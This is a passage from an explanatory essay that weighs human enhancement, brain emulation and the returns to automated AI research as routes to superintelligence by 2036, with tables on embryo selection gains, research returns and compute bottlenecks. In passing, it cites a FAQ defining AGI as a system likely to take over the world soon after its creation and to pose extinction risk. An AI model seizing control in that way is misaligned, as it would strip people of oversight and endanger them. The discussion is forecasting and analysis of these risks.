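Embryo selection applies such a score during in vitro fertilisation (IVF). A clinic fertilises several eggs, takes a few cells from each embryo, reads their DNA and transfers the highest-scoring embryo to the womb. In a 2014 paper, Carl Shulman and Bostrom estimated that choosing the best of two embryos would raise IQ by about 4 points on average, and the best of a thousand by about 24.

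A short formula reproduces their figures:

expected gain = *m* × 15 × √(*R*² ÷ 2)

IQ has a standard deviation of 15 points, and *R*² is the share of the variation in IQ between people that the genetic score predicts. The formula halves *R*² because embryos with the same parents have about half as much genetic variation among them as the general population. The factor *m* is how far the best of several random draws lies above the average, in standard deviations. It is 0.56 for two embryos and 3.24 for a thousand, so going from two embryos to a thousand increases the gain less than sixfold.

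Shulman and Bostrom assumed that predicted IQ would vary among the embryos with a standard deviation of 7.5 points, which requires an *R*² of 50%. That was an assumption about future science. According to *SRG 4*, common genetic variants explained about half of the variation in one kind of intelligence among adults, but the scores available in 2014 predicted only 1–2%. The gains are much smaller with weaker scores:

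| Embryos to choose from | Gain if the score predicts 50% of variation | Gain at 10% | Gain at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 points | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 11.5 points | 5.2 | 2.3 |
| 100 | 18.8 points | 8.4 | 3.8 |
| 1,000 | 24.3 points | 10.9 | 4.9 |

The geneticist Shai Carmi and his colleagues made this criticism in 2019. They calculated that selection using the scores available then would gain about 2.5 IQ points on average, and that results for individual children would vary widely. An IVF patient also normally has a handful of embryos, not a thousand, and some of them will not lead to a birth.

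Even a gain of 24 IQ points would not make anyone superintelligent. It would raise a child who would otherwise have had an IQ of 100 to 124, a level that about one person in twenty reaches anyway.

Bostrom puts more hope in iterated embryo selection. A laboratory would turn cells from the best embryos into eggs and sperm, combine these into new embryos, and repeat the selection for many generations before any child is born. Another proposal, called "spell-checking", is to edit out the small harmful mutations that everyone carries. Bostrom thinks genetic technologies might eventually produce a population whose average member is smarter than anyone who has ever lived.

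But researchers estimated the genetic effects from people within the normal range. Nobody knows whether those effects would still add up in a genome with far more favourable variants than any person has had, or what else those variants would change. In the discussion of *SRG 4*, one participant objects that the effect of one gene depends on other genes. Other participants reply that simple addition explains most inherited variation, which is a good defence of modest selection but little evidence about such extreme genomes.

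Another participant doubts that even a person far more intelligent than the mathematician John von Neumann would be superintelligent. Such a person might master any one field better than anybody else, but would lack the time or memory to master them all.

### Twenty-five years per generation

Embryo selection is unlikely to matter by 2036, more because of the time it takes than because of the size of the gain. If parents choose an embryo in 2027, the child is born in about 2028, is eight years old at the end of 2036, and becomes a 25-year-old researcher in about 2053.

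In the same discussion, someone rewrites Good's argument with an "ultraintelligent person" in place of the machine. The logic is much the same, but each generation takes about 25 years if people have to grow up before they can contribute. Iterated selection would complete several rounds of breeding in one laboratory project, but the children would still have to grow up before they could do research.

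An online *FAQ* on reprogenetics, the use of reproductive technology to choose or change a future child's genes, accepts much of this objection. If AGI comes within 15 years, its author writes, reprogenetics is "almost totally useless". (AGI here means a system that can improve itself and would probably take over the world soon after its creation, a much higher bar than matching the median person.)

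The author doubts that anyone should be confident of such a short timeline. Current models get most of their abilities from human examples, need far more data than people to learn something new, and are worse at inventing useful concepts. AI may write code for researchers, but the author doubts that coding is the bottleneck in the most important research. However, newer training methods already let models learn some solutions that no person has shown them.

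The *FAQ* also argues that enhancement would be valuable even if it probably arrives too late. Suppose AGI would be fatal, but enhanced people could make the world safe from it in 40 years instead of 50. The benefit of this acceleration is the probability that AGI would otherwise have arrived during those ten years. With a 5% chance of AGI in each year, that probability is:

0.95^40 − 0.95^50 ≈ 0.05

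The *FAQ* works through yearly chances of 5% and 10%, and the same calculation at 20% shows how quickly the benefit disappears:

| Yearly chance of AGI | Median wait | Chance of no AGI by 2053 | Reduction in risk from help in year 40 instead of year 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | about 14 years | 25% | 5 percentage points |
| 10% | about 7 years | 6% | 1 percentage point |
| 20% | about 3 years | 0.2% | 0.01 percentage points |

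Reducing the risk of human extinction by one percentage point would be worth a great deal, so this is a reasonable argument for funding the research. But it assumes that the enhanced people would succeed. It also gives no reason to expect enhancement before AI, since a 5% chance of AGI each year implies a 75% chance that it arrives by 2053.

### Enhancing adults

Yudkowsky favours enhancing adults because this avoids the wait for enhanced children to grow up. He has suggested gene therapy for volunteers willing to take very large risks.

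The known ways to improve adult intelligence are weak. Bostrom doubts that drugs will help much. The writer Gwern Branwen, who has studied them, told the reading group that he would not be surprised if the supplement creatine gave ordinary people 3 IQ points. Average IQ scores rose by about 3 points a decade for much of the twentieth century, probably for several reasons, including better nutrition. Such changes matter for a whole population, but they do not bring anyone close to superintelligence.

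The *FAQ* argues that strong enhancement of adults could take decades to develop. Researchers can learn about genes from the many people who already carry different variants, but when they test a new treatment on an adult brain, they may wait a year for a single result. Even then, the volunteer may score higher on the second intelligence test only because of practice. Animals are of little use for measuring gains in human-like intelligence. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility of childhood, and the skull and blood-brain barrier make it hard to deliver cells, drugs or electrodes on a large scale.

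The *FAQ* says its author would still consider joining a Manhattan Project-scale effort to enhance adults. Such an effort could run many experiments in parallel, but each would take months or years.

Brain-computer interfaces read signals from the brain, send signals into it, or both. Neuralink implanted its first patient in January 2024 and had implanted twelve people by September 2025. It reported that the first patient, who is paralysed, could control a cursor at about 8 bits per second, while its engineers managed about 10 with an ordinary mouse. In 2023, researchers at Stanford decoded the attempted speech of a woman with the nerve disease ALS at 62 words a minute, less than half the speed of normal conversation.

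These are major advances for people who cannot move or speak, but so far the devices mostly restore abilities that healthy people already have. A faster connection may not make anybody much smarter. *SRG 4* gives Bostrom's reasons: surgery is risky, the eyes already take in information very well, and the brain probably has other bottlenecks. He also doubts that knowledge could pass directly from one brain to another, because each brain represents concepts differently.

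A commenter on *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* says that a hybrid could combine the strengths of people and machines, as teams of chess players and computers once did. But chess programs have since become so strong that a human partner adds little. The same might happen in a hybrid mind, with the machine doing more and more of the thinking.

The *FAQ* estimates that each tenfold increase in the number of electrodes may take several years and that a large gain in intelligence may require several such increases. No one has yet shown that an implant raises a healthy adult's general intelligence.

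### Copying a brain

Whole brain emulation would avoid the need to understand intelligence. In an article for The Conversation, Bostrom describes how technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them under many microscopes. Software would trace the connections between neurons and combine this map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer would then run the resulting model.

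Bostrom expects brain emulation to require very advanced technology but no deep new theory. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* gives his estimate that the necessary scanning, image interpretation and hardware could all be available "by very roughly mid-century". In a survey he ran with Vincent Müller, 46% of participants at conferences on AGI chose emulation as one of the approaches likely to contribute most to human-level AI, but none of the respondents among the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

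In 1986, scientists published a nearly complete wiring diagram of the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. In 2024, a collaboration published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 140,000 neurons. In 2025, another team published a map of one cubic millimetre of mouse brain, containing about 200,000 cells. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons and a volume of more than a million cubic millimetres.

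The number of neurons in the largest complete map grew about 460-fold in 38 years, doubling roughly every four years. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many neurons as a fly's. At the same pace, the first complete human map would come in the early 2100s. Reaching it by 2036 would require a doubling about every seven months. Two maps are too few to establish a reliable trend, and better microscopes and image analysis could speed up the work a great deal, but the remaining gap is very large.

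A map of which neurons connect is also not enough to emulate a brain, because it doesn't fully show how strongly the neurons influence one another or how they change with experience. Researchers have used the fly map to build a simple simulation that correctly predicted some of the neurons involved in feeding and grooming, but this is far from a digital fly that learns and behaves like the original. The physicist Richard Jones, cited in *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, thinks emulation is infeasible because it would have to model the brain down to the level of molecules.

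The first successful human emulation would have roughly human intelligence, since it would be a copy of a person. It would become superintelligent only if it ran much faster, worked with many copies of itself or improved its own design. This could happen quickly if there were a hardware overhang. One participant in the reading group sees emulation as an unusual chance for a discontinuity, because people would be copying a finished design instead of inventing one step by step.

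Bostrom expects emulation research to succeed partially before anyone can copy a whole mind. AI developers could then use what brain researchers have learned to build "neuromorphic" AI, which imitates some features of the brain without copying a particular brain. Emulation research might therefore lead to superintelligence through AI.

### Does AI research need smarter people?

Enhanced scientists would probably speed up AI research. Bostrom thinks human enhancement "would hasten the day when machines overtake us", since smarter people would make better computer scientists.

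AI research may not need enhanced people to succeed. Unenhanced researchers have made all the progress so far, and AI increasingly helps them. Enhanced people would matter most if AI research ran out of ideas for decades, as it might if LeCun is right about language models and nobody finds a replacement. Even then, an unenhanced person might find the missing idea, and children conceived now would be too young to find it by 2036. Neuroscience is more likely to make a difference by then, but using its ideas to build AI is still AI research.

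### Choosing enhancement over AI

Yudkowsky considers alignment too hard for people as they are now. He wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence, and sees enhanced human intelligence as the best hope of eventually making it safe.

The *FAQ* makes a similar argument. It considers a halt to AGI research a top priority, but argues that political agreements may not last forever, so the pause would be wasted unless someone used it to find a more permanent solution. Smarter people might solve alignment, keep a ban in force or reduce the reasons for building AGI. Very few people work on enhancement, so an additional researcher could make more difference there than in AI safety.

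Bostrom shares some of the enthusiasm, but his goal is a better-managed transition to machine superintelligence. In 2009, he wrote that methods of enhancing individual and collective intelligence "ought to be vigorously pursued". His article for The Conversation calls enhancement perhaps the most attractive path to machine superintelligence, because more competent people would oversee the transition, though he accepts that it would then come somewhat sooner.

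He also sees possible advantages in developing emulation before AI. *Superintelligence 27* explains that this might slow the takeoff and so allow better control. A second transition, from emulations to AI, might still follow. It should be less explosive, because emulations would already be fast and numerous, and they might control an AI more easily if their abilities were closer to its own. But work on emulation might accidentally produce neuromorphic AI, which Bostrom considers an undesirable path because its builders could succeed without understanding what they had made.

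Commenters on *New cause area*, a post that argues for human enhancement as a cause for the effective altruism movement, raise several objections. One points out that intelligent people can also be tribal, biased or destructive, and suggests first building an aligned AI, which could then help develop enhancement more quickly and safely. Another warns that societies have repeatedly committed atrocities against groups they considered genetically inferior, and that inventors have little say in how governments use their technology. Others object that any revival of eugenics would do harm, whatever its supporters intend.

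The post answers that parents should make these choices freely, that the methods should be cheap and widely available, and that governments must not pressure anyone to use them. Access is also a question of fairness between families and countries. The post puts public support at very roughly 45% for genetic choices that prevent disease and 30% for those that raise intelligence.

Genetic enhancement would certainly be slower than a software intelligence explosion. Parents and doctors would have years to notice problems before the children had any influence, and the children could not be copied as software can. These limits are the best reason to think enhancement would be easier to govern. But that advantage depends on stopping or greatly slowing AI research for decades. If AI companies continue as they are, a society that also funds enhancement will get both technologies, probably AI first.

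### Help from AI, and the conditions for 2036

AI might speed up the other routes. *Biological superintelligence*, a post that proposes enhanced or emulated brains as an alternative to AI alignment, suggests using AI systems more capable than AlphaFold 2 and GPT-4 but still below AGI to help create a biological superintelligence first. Such systems could trace neurons in brain images, improve genetic predictions or propose new ways to grow egg cells.

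AI systems that helped with neuroscience could not make a child grow up in five years, and experiments on adults would still take time. AI research has fewer such delays. The same systems could also write code and test training methods, so general progress in AI is likely to speed up AI research at least as much as it speeds up neuroscience, unless governments or companies direct it elsewhere.

If a limited AI helped scientists scan a brain, and the resulting emulation became the first superintelligence, emulation would have arrived first. AI would count as first if it was already superintelligent when it designed the scanner. Bostrom expected a superintelligence to be able to develop both human enhancement and uploading quickly, so these technologies may well arrive soon after superintelligent AI, even if neither is a competing route to the first superintelligence.

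Another route could produce the first superintelligence by the end of 2036 only if AI research stalled or fell short in the meantime. Embryo selection could not do it by then, because the oldest children selected from now on would still be in primary school. Brain emulation would have to progress from the fly brain to the human brain within the decade. It would also require a working model of how human neurons behave and enough computing to run the copy far faster than a person or in large numbers. Enhancing an adult to that level would require a treatment that nobody has yet identified, with an effect many times larger than that of any known drug or implant, and time for the person to learn to use the new abilities.

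## Whether returns to AI research are high enough

The returns to research effort, *r*, determine whether a fully automated AI research loop speeds up or slows down. People who expect a software intelligence explosion think automated labour will grow faster than the difficulty of finding improvements, while sceptics such as Thorstad expect the reverse.

The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that steady progress takes more and more research in fields including farming, drug development and computer chips. Thorstad cites their finding that the research behind each doubling of transistor numbers rose eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014.

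The same history also implies a high *r*, so it doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion. Over those 43 years, research effort doubled a little over four times and transistor numbers doubled about 21 times. Each doubling of effort came with about five doublings of transistors, even though progress kept getting harder. (As Chan and colleagues note, Bloom and his co-authors measured effort by spending, which also pays for equipment, so extra researchers alone would have achieved less.) Chip progress still didn't become self-accelerating, because a chip with more transistors cannot do an engineer's job, and companies had to keep hiring people.

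The number of researchers in the United States took about seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan and colleagues think that under full automation, today's efficiency gains could expand an AI workforce by the same factor within months or years.

### Estimates from published papers

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They took the rate of software improvement from earlier studies of how quickly the computing needed for a given performance falls. For research effort they counted papers in OpenAlex, a public catalogue of research, so effort on language models meant papers tagged with both "natural language processing" and "deep learning". (Chan and colleagues describe the measure as a count of authors.)

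| Field | Central estimate of *r* | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Reinforcement learning | Above 1 | 0.38–2.71 |

All three central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, but in two of the fields the interval extends below 1, where a fully automated loop would slow down. Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho had earlier estimated 0.83 for computer chess. The chess data are much better, because ratings record how strong the programs were each year, while Ho and Whitfill had only an average growth rate for each field. The best-measured field therefore has the lowest estimate, which slightly weakens the case for an explosion, although chess programs are a poor stand-in for language models.

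Counting papers also misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the residual connections in language models, which owe a great deal to work on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a different measure, based on OpenAI's staff and its spending on computing since late 2022. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold and spending about 3.7-fold, while software became about three times as efficient. If computing counts for two-thirds of the research effort, these figures imply an *r* just under 1. But this measure leaves out people who work elsewhere, including the academics whose ideas OpenAI uses. Academic research has probably grown more slowly, so including it would lower the growth in effort and raise *r*.

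Growth in computing probably makes the published estimates too high. Suppose research labour doubles and software becomes four times as efficient, which gives an *r* of 2. If half of that progress was possible only because researchers had bigger computers, labour by itself produced one doubling, and *r* is 1. Davidson suggests in an online comment that each new scale of hardware may have offered easy discoveries that nobody had yet looked for. A software explosion on a fixed stock of chips would not open up new scales. He adds that the effect may be limited because the most important experiments are about as big as the largest training runs. Those runs have grown along with the hardware, so researchers can't do more such experiments than before.

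(If progress also depends on how many experiments the chips allow, Ho and Whitfill calculate that the effective *r* with fixed chips is only about a third of their estimates, and below 1 in every field.)

Leaving out post-training has the opposite effect. Most estimates of software progress cover little besides pretraining, but individual post-training techniques have often improved models as much as 5 to 30 times more training compute would. If software has improved faster than these studies assume, and research effort has grown no faster than they assume, *r* is higher than they report. Nobody has measured either bias well enough to say which is larger.

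All these figures come from a period of fairly steady growth. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measuring the returns to research outside such periods as a task for future research.

### Ten doublings at different returns

Small differences in *r* greatly affect the timeline. To illustrate, the table below applies Chan and colleagues' equation to several values of *r*. The table does not come from their paper. It fixes β, which measures how quickly research gets harder, at 1 and assumes the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months.

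| *r* | Length of the tenth doubling | Time for all ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 | Half a day | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.3 months | 26 months |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 45 months |
| 0.8 | 15.7 months | 91 months |
| 0.4 | 16 years | 46 years |

Ten doublings make software about a thousand times better. If companies fully automated AI research at the start of 2030, they would reach that thousandfold improvement in early 2032 with an *r* of 1.2, but not until the summer of 2037 with an *r* of 0.8. Both values are well inside the intervals for computer vision and reinforcement learning. Nobody knows whether superintelligence would take a thousandfold improvement, or much more or less.

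The starting pace matters too. With the eightfold initial speed-up in Forethought's median case, the first doubling takes about 17 days, and ten doublings take less than a year even if *r* is 0.8.

### More tasks and cheaper work

The usual equation implies that a large enough group of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, finds this implausible and proposes a model that separates capability from efficiency. Capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much work it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute.

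If only efficiency improves, AI needs almost no resources for its own tasks, but people still have to do the rest, and that eventually limits the speed of research. If only capability improves, a company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more and more tasks. An explosion therefore requires both to grow fast enough, and extra growth in one cannot make up for too little in the other.

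The model also gives a ceiling on research when AI labour is unlimited:

maximum research output = human labour × (1 ÷ (1 − α))^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here α is the share of tasks AI can do and σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a lack of work on another. With σ at zero, the formula is Amdahl's law. Tadepalli's central value is 0.61, and the ceiling is then far higher:

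| Share of tasks AI can do | Most that research can speed up if σ is 0 | Most that research can speed up if σ is 0.61 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 6 times |
| 90% | 10 times | About 370 times |
| 99% | 100 times | About 130,000 times |

A laboratory would need a vast amount of AI labour to approach the figures in the last column. Nobody has measured σ for AI research either. Tadepalli borrows the value 0.61 from an economic model of automation.

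He then estimates whether capability and efficiency are growing fast enough. He combines four studies on efficiency, which together suggest that the computing power needed for a fixed task falls about 2.5-fold a year. Research staff at the leading companies grow about 2.4-fold a year. The two rates are nearly equal, so the returns are just above 1.

To measure capability, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, the length of task that AI completes half the time. It has doubled every 131 days since 2023, and he attributes 46% of that growth to software and the rest to more computing. He estimates that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work that only people could do before. These estimates put capability returns well above 1.

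| | Central estimate | 95% interval | Share of simulations above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability returns | 3.45 | 0.60–8.22 | 85% |
| Efficiency returns | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | 56% |
| Both at once | – | – | 49% |

The simulations draw 200,000 combinations of values from the ranges Tadepalli considers plausible. An explosion occurs in 49% of them, but he warns against reading this as a probability, because the result depends on how he chose the ranges. He is more confident that efficiency is the more likely bottleneck, since it has the lower returns in 80% of the simulations.

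The 60% figure is shaky because it depends on how human work divides between short and long tasks, which Tadepalli estimates from METR's test tasks. Only 15 of the tasks he uses took people more than four hours, and none took more than 18.5. A research project can take months, so the data leave out the tasks that matter most for full automation. Still, being wrong about any one of these inputs would not be enough to overturn the result. If a longer horizon automates as little work as Tadepalli thinks possible, capability returns are still about 1.4, and if σ is zero they are about 1.3. They fall to about 0.5 only if both are true.

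The model leaves out the computing power that experiments require, which Tadepalli considers one of the biggest potential obstacles to an explosion. It also treats AI that is better than the best human researchers, for instance at choosing what to study, only as a cheaper way to do the same task. And it assumes that some tasks always remain for people, so it can't describe a fully automated laboratory. In such a laboratory, no human work would slow the rest, and the outcome would presumably depend on efficiency, where the estimate is closest to 1.

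### How fast software improves

Knowing the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether Tadepalli's model produces an explosion, while knowing everything else would remove only 24%. When the simulations are ranked by their rate of efficiency progress, none of the slowest fifth explode and 85% of the fastest fifth do.

Published estimates of software progress vary widely. In an essay for Epoch AI, Anson Ho collected estimates of how much the training compute needed for a given ability falls each year. In 2024, he and his colleagues estimated that it falls threefold, and in 2025, using a different method, they estimated sixfold. Aaron Scher's estimate is about twentyfold, with a range from 2 to 200. Ho's best guess, with post-training included, is tenfold, and he gives an 80% chance that the figure is between 2 and 50.

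The choice among these numbers changes *r* a great deal. If research staff grow 2.4-fold a year, as in Tadepalli's calculation, the implied values are:

| Yearly improvement in software | Implied *r* |
|---|---|
| 2-fold | 0.8 |
| 3-fold | 1.3 |
| 6-fold | 2.1 |
| 10-fold | 2.7 |
| 20-fold | 3.5 |

Assuming that software improves tenfold a year rather than threefold doubles *r*. But the figures for staff and software growth should cover the same years, and Ho isn't sure that software was already improving tenfold a year before the recent boom in post-training.

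The estimates differ partly because data is scarce. Companies often keep their training compute secret, and models reach top scores so quickly that few tests can track progress for long. A common method compares the training compute of older and newer models with similar ability, but it can give absurd results. For example, GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that pace, the compute needed to reach the same ability would fall 244 million-fold in a year.

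Statistical models avoid such extremes but need strong assumptions. One of Ho's papers assumed that every company has equally good software at any given time, which is plainly false. Parker Whitfill has argued that without this assumption, estimated growth could be up to nine times slower, and Ho calls the criticism potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal".

Researchers also disagree about what counts as software progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 appeared almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly improvement would make the later model's software about a million times as efficient, yet their designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks much of the gap comes from better training data, along with a few innovations that save more computing the larger the model is. Some of that data was generated by larger models. DistilBERT, a small language model trained to imitate a bigger one, kept 97% of the bigger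 model's abilities with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually count only the compute used to train the small model, which makes software progress look faster than it was.

The cost of running models is more relevant to the size of an automated workforce, but it is no easier to interpret. The price of reaching a fixed test score has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the test and the score. A study that Tadepalli uses removes the effect of better hardware and finds that the price fell about threefold a year for open models on graduate-level science questions.

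Tadepalli gives that study half the weight in his average and divides the other half equally among three more. One of those three counts only improvements that work equally well at any scale, and estimates their total gain from 2012 to 2023 at 2.6-fold. Excluding that study would raise the efficiency returns from 1.07 to about 1.26, a change larger than the current estimate's margin above 1.

After reviewing the evidence, Ho considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than he did before, mainly because he expects shortages of computing power to hold it back. He still gives roughly a 15% chance that software could improve 100,000-fold in a year once AI research is automated.

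### Tasks that resist automation

An *r* below 1 in software might not rule out explosive growth, because AI could also speed up other fields. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models an economy in which research in one sector makes research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design chips, and better chips would help software researchers. Higher output also funds more research. Growth becomes explosive if these feedback loops together outweigh diminishing returns, so a loop too weak to sustain itself could still contribute.

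In a simple simulation based on recent AI trends, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of research in other sectors. Within six years, the model reaches a singularity, the point at which its quantities become infinite. In practice, that would mean extremely fast growth until some physical limit stopped it.

Tasks that AI cannot yet do slow this growth, but an explosion is still possible in the model if those tasks are automated quickly enough. In Tadepalli's model, too, research can keep accelerating even though people always have some work left. In both models, the share of work left to people has to shrink fast, but Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has good data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate or how much they would delay the rest.

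Ho and Whitfill want researchers to run experiments instead of fitting more curves to old data. Researchers could, for example, train models on old and new data with the same algorithm to measure how much of the progress came from data. A commenter on their essay proposes studying the difficult tasks directly and measuring how quickly AI is gaining the abilities it lacks for them, such as learning from few examples or continuing to learn on the job.

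The simulation by Davidson and colleagues lets hardware improve, so it describes AI research alone but not a software intelligence explosion. If the six years began when software research was fully automated, companies would have to reach that point by the end of 2030 to be sure of meeting the 2036 deadline on this schedule.

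## Whether compute, data and time hold back the loop

High returns to research would not produce an explosion if the automated researchers ran short of compute, data or time. Millions of them would have to share the same chips for their experiments. Their models would have to learn about fields where good examples are scarce, and each new generation would take time to train.

### Experiments on a fixed stock of chips

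Testing a new idea in AI usually means training models with it. If the number of researchers grows a thousandfold while the number of chips stays the same, most of their ideas could end up waiting to be tested.

Economists call two inputs substitutes if plenty of one can make up for a shortage of the other, and complements if it mostly cannot. Research labour can replace some computing, because more or better researchers can choose experiments more carefully, stop the failures early and test ideas on smaller models. Tadepalli used the elasticity of substitution, σ, for different tasks within research, but here it compares labour with compute:

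output = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1 ÷ ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1) ÷ σ

Labour and compute have equal weight in this version, and both start at 1. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and the labour term shrinks towards zero as labour grows. With compute still at 1, unlimited labour leaves (½)^(1 ÷ ρ), which is the same as:

maximum output = 2^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Research can speed up at most 2-fold if the elasticity is 0.5, which makes the exponent 1, and at most 16-fold if the elasticity is 0.8, which makes the exponent 4.

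| σ | Speed-up from 10 times the labour | From 1,000 times the labour | From unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2.9 | 17 | 512 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 | No limit |

When labour grows only tenfold, the rows differ by less than a factor of two, so it is hard to tell from ordinary years of growth which row describes AI research.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tried to measure σ anyway. They collected 27 company-years of data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. For each year, they compared the computing a company used per employee with the price of computing relative to wages. If companies shift much more of their budget to computing when it gets cheaper, they are probably using it in place of labour.

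Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers from two versions of the model. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, which makes labour and compute strong substitutes. When they instead counted the experiments a company could run at the scale of the largest training runs, σ was −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A value of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

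The answers differ because the price of computing fell while the price of a large experiment rose. If computing becomes half as expensive but the largest training runs use four times as much of it, an experiment of that size costs twice as much. Companies spent a growing share of their budgets on computing, which suggests that it is replacing something else if the relevant price is that of computing, but that companies can't do without it if the relevant price is that of a large experiment.

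The data can't show which version is right. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing in most years, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate for the same company and year in which experiments took 90% of research and development computing and final training runs only 10%. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't distort the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but it could distort them badly if the true ratio changed. The version based on large experiments is especially vulnerable, because assuming a constant ratio means the number of such experiments never changes in the data.

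Even the version based on raw computing gives a σ of 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate computing prices differently. Labour and compute are complements at that value, but the formula above would still allow a speed-up of about 300 times, so how far σ is below 1 matters more than whether it is below 1.

Any σ below 1 rules out endless acceleration on fixed chips, unless software becomes easier to improve as it gets better. Whitfill and Wu find that implausible, because human researchers could then have caused an explosion without AI.

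The supply of chips is growing, though, and in this formula ten times as much computing raises the ceiling tenfold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that the supply of AI chips grows about 3.3-fold a year, or tenfold in just under two years, although shortages of power or money may slow it. A compute bottleneck is therefore a better argument against a software intelligence explosion than against superintelligence by 2036. But if research depends on experiments as large as the biggest training runs, new chips won't help if companies use them all to make those runs bigger.

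### Davidson's case against a compute bottleneck

Researchers at Epoch AI made an early version of the objection using a study of American manufacturing, which found a σ of 0.7 between labour and capital. The same value in AI research would limit its speed-up to about five times. Tom Davidson replies to them in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025).

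Economists' estimates for other industries imply that software progress could reach at most between 2 and 100 times its present speed, depending on the estimate. Davidson finds a limit below 10 times implausible. An unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers could design far better experiments, optimise every part of the training process and look for entirely new methods. A washing-machine factory offers no comparable opportunities for improvement.

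The studies also measure the effect of hiring more workers, not of making workers smarter or faster at thinking. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone at a company were as good as its best researcher instead of its median one. The median answer was six times.

Davidson adds that the ratio of labour to capital in such studies usually varies only about twofold, and that most of them measure output soon after the ratio changes. With more time, firms find ways of working that make better use of whatever they have plenty of. He thinks fast automated researchers might reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks.

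His most important point is that better software reduces the compute each experiment needs. If algorithms become twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability. The number of experiments can then grow along with the workforce, even if the number of chips doesn't.

A sceptic could answer that only experiments nearly as large as the largest training runs count, and that better software doesn't let laboratories run more of them. Davidson replies that laboratories may be able to learn enough from small experiments. He also points out that the largest runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing for a decade. The world can therefore run fewer such experiments than it could ten years ago, yet algorithms have kept improving.

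Davidson concludes that σ is most likely between about 0.83 and 1, and that compute would hardly slow the early stages of an explosion. That may be too optimistic, because with a thousand times the labour, the formula gives a speed-up of 32 times at a σ of 1 but only 10 times at 0.83. He gives a 10–40% chance that effective training compute could grow at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. Anson Ho puts the chance of the same gain at roughly 15%.

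Chan and colleagues call the evidence mixed. The limited data suggest that a software explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they have to.

### Innovations that need scale

In his point about the past decade, Davidson assumes that algorithms improved because researchers kept finding better ones. But the same algorithms may have become more valuable as training runs grew.

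Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this on small language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that algorithms for training such models became 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual innovations from those years and measured how much more computing the models then needed. Most innovations saved less than half of the computing. Together, the ones they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain in efficiency at small scale.

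They then compared two kinds of network at several sizes. The LSTM was the standard design for language before the Transformer, which most of today's models use, replaced it. To reach a modest level of performance, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing as the Transformer, and to reach a better level it needed 29 times as much. Gundlach and colleagues extended the trend to the large training runs of 2023:

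| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023's scale |
|---|---|
| From the LSTM to early Transformers | 352 times |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times |
| Other innovations | 2.6 times |
| All together | About 3,360 times |

In a training run about a million times smaller, the total gain might be only 20-fold. Measured logarithmically, the two changes whose value depends on scale account for 88% of the gain at 2023's scale.

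If this is right, much of the seemingly steady progress in algorithms came from using a few discoveries with more and more computing. A series of ever larger modern models appears to gain 63% a year in algorithmic efficiency when measured against the LSTM, but nothing when measured against an ordinary Transformer. Automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would lose this source of progress and have to make up for it with new ideas.

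They would also find it harder to recognise good ideas, since an innovation that is very valuable in a large run may look unremarkable in a small one. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, on the opposite problem of innovations that look good in small tests but disappoint in large ones. Both problems weaken Davidson's hope that laboratories could rely on small experiments.

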